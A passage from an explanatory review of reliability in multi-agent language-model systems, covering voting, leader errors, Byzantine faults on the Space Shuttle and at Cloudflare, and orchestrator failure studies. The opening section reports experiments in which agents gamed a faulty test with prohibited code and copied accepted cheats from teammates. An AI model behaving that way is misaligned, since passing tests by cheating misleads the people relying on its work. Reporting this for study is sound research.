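Agents can copy bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote prohibited code to pass the faulty test.

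Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat listed in the record as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The team instructions also contributed to the cheating, because they included a sentence explaining that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence, 44% of agents cheated even when there was no cheat to copy, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

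Vaid found evidence that agents who see an accepted cheat learn both that the system tolerates cheating and how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated, so rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it.

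Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

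Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results weaken any guarantee that assumes a fixed number of faulty agents. If one agent in a group of nine cheats and 94% of the others follow, the group ends up with more than eight faulty agents on average. Honest debaters in *MADBench* rarely abandoned a right answer, but they did not face a test that only a wrong answer could pass. When agents do face such a test, keeping their work private until all have submitted it is probably safer than relying on the voting rule.

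### When to check a unanimous vote

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows that when agents share evidence and only some of their decisions can be checked, it can be a mistake to check the ones with the closest votes. In the paper's model, nine agents vote between two options. On 90% of questions, each agent is independently wrong 20% of the time. On the other 10%, something they share, such as a bad document, makes each agent wrong 80% or 90% of the time.

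All nine agents are right on an ordinary question with probability 0.8⁹ = 0.134, and almost never all wrong. If the bad document makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, they are all wrong with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The share of unanimous votes that are wrong is therefore

(0.1 × 0.387)/(0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.134) = 24.3%.

The next table gives the same calculation for every possible margin.

| Vote | Majority wrong (80% error with bad evidence) | Majority wrong (90% error with bad evidence) |
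|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the middle column, bad evidence leaves some agents unconvinced, and close votes are the riskiest. In the last column, bad evidence misleads nearly all the agents at once, so unanimous votes are riskier than close ones. A 6–3 vote is then the safest result, because some disagreement suggests that the agents are not all making the same mistake.

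Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared ways of choosing which votes to send to a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the share of final decisions that were wrong when about a quarter of the votes were checked.

| Votes checked | 80% error with bad evidence | 90% error with bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random votes | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
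| Votes where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

The best policy depends on how often votes at each margin are wrong, so a designer would first have to check a random sample. Some evidence suggests that unanimous errors are common in practice. The nine judges in Kohli's study were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

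### Leaders that share their workers' errors

A leader built on the same model as its workers tends to share their errors. Suppose a worker and a leader each misjudge 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, the leader would repeat 20% of the worker's errors. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, it would repeat about 62% if both models came from the same family and 47% if they came from different families.

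In an extreme case of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, bad evidence that misleads the workers always misleads the verifier too. If the verifier checks every decision, 11.80% are wrong, slightly more than with no checks.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself. A leader chosen for authority rather than ability may therefore overrule its best workers.

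Choosing a leader from a different developer is only a partial remedy for errors that the leader shares with its workers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana used classifiers applied to models' internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a leader's own accuracy and its record with particular workers are more useful guides than its developer.

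Using the same model is not always a serious weakness, however. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it and the workers were all gpt-5.6-luna. The reviewer only had to recognise a broken rule, and no faulty test rewarded it for missing one. A leader with a different task can catch errors that arise from the workers' situation. If the errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge, the leader needs something the workers did not have, such as hidden tests or an independent source.

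## Failures observed in working systems

Incident reports show which faults occur without researchers introducing them, as they would in an experiment. The reports are weaker evidence of how often faults occur, because engineers write up striking failures and rarely record uneventful hours in the same detail.

### Voting on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same software on the same data, which extends triple modular redundancy to four machines. According to *Computers in Spaceflight*, a NASA history, the projected risk of losing a similar aircraft was three in a million flights with three computers and four in a billion with four. Adding one computer would therefore reduce the risk 750-fold, which is plausible only if the computers fail independently.

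The voting took place in the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces. Each actuator had four channels, each controlled by a different computer. If one computer sent a wrong command, the other three channels physically overpowered the one it controlled. Voting happened separately in each actuator, so no single vote counter could corrupt all the decisions. Sklaroff points out in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* that a faulty computer could keep sending wrong commands without affecting the flight, so the other computers did not have to detect the fault immediately.

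A second vote identified the faulty computer. Each computer added up its critical outputs and sent the total to the others several times a second. If a computer repeatedly received a total that differed from its own, it voted to mark the sender as failed. Two such votes triggered a warning to the crew, who then had to switch the computer off by hand. NASA left this step to the crew because an error in the shared software could otherwise have made the computers shut each other down.

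Voting cannot identify the faulty computer once only two are left. They can detect that they disagree, but each then has to test itself. Sklaroff calculated that if these tests caught the faulty computer only half the time, two computers would be no safer than one. Perfect tests would make losing the whole set 5.5 times less likely on a typical mission.

In the first landing test of the prototype *Enterprise*, one computer failed just as the craft separated from the Boeing 747 carrying it. The design tolerated the failure, and the crew landed safely.

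### A backup with different software

The Shuttle's four-way vote gave no protection against a mistake in the software that all four computers shared. Identical software on redundant computers normally fails on all of them at once, according to NASA training slides (2022). NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that this concern, together with the complexity of keeping four computers in step, led to the addition of a fifth computer as a backup. It held a separately written program that could complete the ascent or bring the Shuttle home. The backup took no part in the vote, but the crew could make it the single leader by pressing a button.

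Separately written software reduces shared errors but can cause other problems. John Garman, who worked on the Shuttle's software at NASA, said that by adding separately written backup software, "we probably did more damage to the system as a whole". Garman thought the backup took pressure off the developers of the main software, who were no longer solely responsible for the crew's survival. The main software also needed compromises to work alongside a backup that scheduled its tasks differently. In an article that NASA excerpts, Garman describes how the backup delayed the first launch in April 1981 when it failed to start about 20 minutes before the scheduled time, while the other four computers were running.

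Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. A NASA bulletin on these incidents reports that the software was much more likely to produce wrong output than no output, and that restarting it was ineffective. Missing code caused 40% of the failures, often because the programmers had not anticipated a situation.

This is a problem for designs that protect only against crashes. The collection may exaggerate the difference, though, because a program that stops responding and recovers after a restart is less likely to become a historic incident.

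### Byzantine faults without an attacker

Byzantine faults don't require malice, although the story of the treacherous generals suggests that they do. Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, has collected cases with colleagues that show this. He defines a Byzantine fault as one that "presents different symptoms to different observers", whether or not anyone intends it. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, draws on real cases, including a series of incidents that nearly grounded a major type of airliner. Their later paper, *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), aimed to dispel the belief that the problem is a myth.

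NASA's *Test Stories* describes a clear example from 13 May 2008, when the Shuttle was being prepared on the ground for mission STS-124. Computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed with all the others, and the countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting, the last two computers split as well, so that no two of the four agreed, even though none of them was faulty.

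The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four computers. The crack distorted the signal so that some bits were too weak for some of the computers to read. Whether a computer missed them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varies with manufacturing, temperature and supply voltage. As the crack widened, the signal worsened and more computers dropped out of agreement.

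NASA concludes that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the procedures for handling it were badly designed. In Lamport and colleagues' terms, the cracked unit was a treacherous commander and the computers were four loyal lieutenants. If the computers had exchanged the values they had received and applied the same rule to them, they could have continued with identical, though possibly wrong, data.

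Driscoll (2010), in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, uses the case to show how surprising component failures can be. A vote that excludes dissenters is dangerous under such a fault because it can remove healthy computers one after another. Driscoll considers it safer to use pairs of processors that check each other and shut down if they disagree. Driscoll also thinks the Shuttle's separately written backup probably would not have helped, presumably because it depended on the same damaged signals.

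A similar fault could occur in a group of language models if a shared tool gave some agents a complete document and others a shortened one. Expelling the agents that disagreed with the majority would then remove honest agents and leave the faulty tool in place.

A failure of the same kind had occurred in a laboratory more than 25 years before the 2008 one. A technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a Shuttle data cable. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, which was strong at some points along the cable and weak at others. Two computers happened to be connected at strong points and two at weak ones, so they split 2–2, which a majority vote cannot resolve. Driscoll mentions several such failures on the Shuttle, with different causes.

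An Airbus A330 was landing at Taipei on 14 June 2020 when all three of its main flight computers shut down. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), a message to a safety mailing list, reports that the spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers stopped working. The aircraft stopped about 10 metres before the end of the runway. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine Generals Problem. The failure was also common to all three computers, so the two spares did not help.

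These cases show that Byzantine faults occur without an attacker, but they are not enough to reliably estimate how often. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with a system. Safety requirements often allow only one failure in 10 million to 1 billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, seeing none in 5,000 hours rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,700 hours. An engineer who has never seen a Byzantine fault therefore has little evidence that such faults are rare enough to ignore.

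Publications don't fill this gap. Driscoll notes that repair staff see more failures than designers but rarely write papers, that organisations dislike admitting failures, and that engineers think a once-in-a-lifetime fault is not worth reporting. However, Driscoll and colleagues gathered their cases to show that the problem is real, so their collection is not a representative sample.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2020

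Unlike the Shuttle's four main computers, three servers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a leader, and they lost it while it was working properly. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes the company's own investigation. The servers ran etcd, a replicated store where other programs keep information they must agree on, such as which database is in charge. The servers used Raft to choose a leader and keep their copies identical.

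At 14:43 UTC on 2 November 2020, a network switch partly failed. It dropped some of the data passing through it but still appeared to be working. If it had failed completely, the machines connected to it would have moved all their traffic to a second switch. Instead, server 1 lost contact with server 3, which was the leader, while server 2 could still reach both. The following steps then repeated:

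1. Server 1 could not reach the leader, so it called an election and voted for itself.
2. Server 2 could still reach server 3 and voted for it.
3. The tie produced no leader that server 1 could reach, so server 1 called another election.

The store cannot accept changes during an election, so it became read-only until the switch recovered.

The failure violated the assumption that a server is either available to everyone or unavailable to everyone. Server 2 could reach the leader, but server 1 could not. Raft's designers had written that the system would work as long as any majority of servers were running and could communicate. Servers 2 and 3 were such a majority, yet server 1, which had a bad connection, repeatedly interrupted them.

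PreVote, an extension to Raft, reduces this risk by holding a trial election first. A server that still hears from the leader rejects other candidates, so server 1 would not have had enough votes to force a real election. But PreVote can cause the opposite problem. A leader that has lost contact with most servers may remain leader because one follower that still hears from it rejects all other candidates. The leader therefore also has to step down when it can't reach a majority.

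The switch recovered after six minutes, but the outage lasted 6 hours and 33 minutes. While etcd was read-only, two groups of databases could not report that their primary databases were healthy. Cloudflare's management software automatically promoted a replacement in each group, without losing data. But because of a defect, the software had to rebuild all the other copies after a promotion. One group handled logins and relied on those copies to share the work, so the load overwhelmed its new primary. At times, only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded, and its dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal.

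In the Cloudflare outage, both the etcd leader and the original primary databases were working when the system tried to replace them. Quick replacement shortens an outage if the leader has failed, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Lianza and Snook had been proud of how fast their system could promote a database. After the outage, Cloudflare adjusted the settings because, for at least one database, replacing the primary could do more harm than the original fault.

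Lianza and Snook originally called the switch failure Byzantine because the servers had conflicting views of the network. In a postscript, they accept that "omission fault" is a better term, since messages went missing but no server sent false ones. The switch failure would still count as Byzantine under Driscoll's broader definition. The distinction affects the remedy because a group can tolerate omission faults without the extra servers and messages of a Byzantine protocol. Lianza and Snook also argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers may implement incorrectly.

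### How often orchestrators get the blame

The closest equivalent to accident investigations for agent software is the study of failed benchmark runs in which nobody injected a fault. These studies examine working systems, but on test tasks rather than in daily use.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. In each one, a GPT-4o orchestrator directed several workers, called executors, which ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People labelled each failure, assigning errors in planning or routing to the orchestrator and errors in tool use to an executor.

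The paper's introduction attributes 32.4% of failures to executors. Its appendix gives 32.3% and attributes the other 67.7% to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, and lowest in web browsing, at 63.8%. If the average gives all four systems equal weight, its share in each of the other two must have been close to 64%.

The paper does not report how many failures the annotators labelled or how often they agreed. They also had only two labels, so they had to choose one even when both agents contributed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small error can spread through several rounds until its origin is unclear, so the responsible agent is hard to identify from the record.

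Orchestrators may also receive more blame because they do more. Suppose the orchestrator makes two decisions for every action by an executor, one to assign the work and one to judge the result. If every decision and action is equally likely to ruin the task, the orchestrator will cause two thirds of the failures, close to the 67.7% that Zhu and colleagues found. That figure therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse at orchestrating than at carrying out tasks. It is still a good reason to check the orchestrator's work, because one agent accounts for so many of the failures.

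Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. An orchestrator can often recover from an executor's mistake, but doing so adds to its work and gives it another chance to fail. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much the executors' outputs affected the orchestrator's uncertainty about which executor to call next. When they replaced those outputs with correct evidence, the initial swings in uncertainty were 84% smaller, according to the model they fitted to the data.

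A better test of the orchestrator's importance is to replace it while using the same kinds of executors. Zhu and colleagues did this on a benchmark of 679 tasks, and the success rate ranged from 7% with DeepSeek-R1 as orchestrator to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they did not compare executors in the same way, so this does not establish which role matters more. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied both roles in their web research task and found that strong workers were more useful than a strong orchestrator.

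A model that reasons well is not necessarily a good orchestrator. GPT-5 completed 12% of the tasks in that role, compared with 30% for the older GPT-4.1. Reducing GPT-5's reasoning effort raised the share of steps it got right from 25% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leaves less attention for the executors' reports. These models are now out of date, but the result is a reason to test a prospective leader in that role instead of relying on its scores from working alone.

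### Failures by type instead of by agent

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified what went wrong without assigning each failure to one agent. They identified 14 types of failure by closely reading about 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did. They then used a language model to apply these types to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. The table shows the three main categories, with shares from the later version of the paper.

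| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

These categories don't correspond to the division between orchestrators and executors. For example, Zhu and colleagues describe orchestrators that lost track of a task and then repeated steps or stopped too early, and they count both as orchestrator failures. Cemri and colleagues would class the repetition as a design failure and the early stop as a verification failure. A designer who blames the orchestrator might first try a better model, while one who blames the design might first try clearer instructions or a stopping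 rule enforced by ordinary code.

Neither study shows whether voting or a single leader is more reliable. All four systems in Zhu and colleagues' analysis had an orchestrator, and voting plays little part in the systems that Cemri and colleagues examined. This is consistent with the survey by Zhao and colleagues, in which a single deciding agent was more common than a vote. The share of failures caused by a leader also doesn't show how often the system fails. An orchestrated system that fails on 10% of tasks is more reliable than a voting system that fails on 20%, even if the leader causes two thirds of the orchestrated system's failures.

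Most of the orchestrator failures that Zhu and colleagues counted were errors in planning and routing, so replacing the leader's final decision with a vote would not remove them. If the orchestrator never assigns an essential part of the task, all the voters may lack the information they need. To correct such errors, the group would have to check the plan before the work begins.
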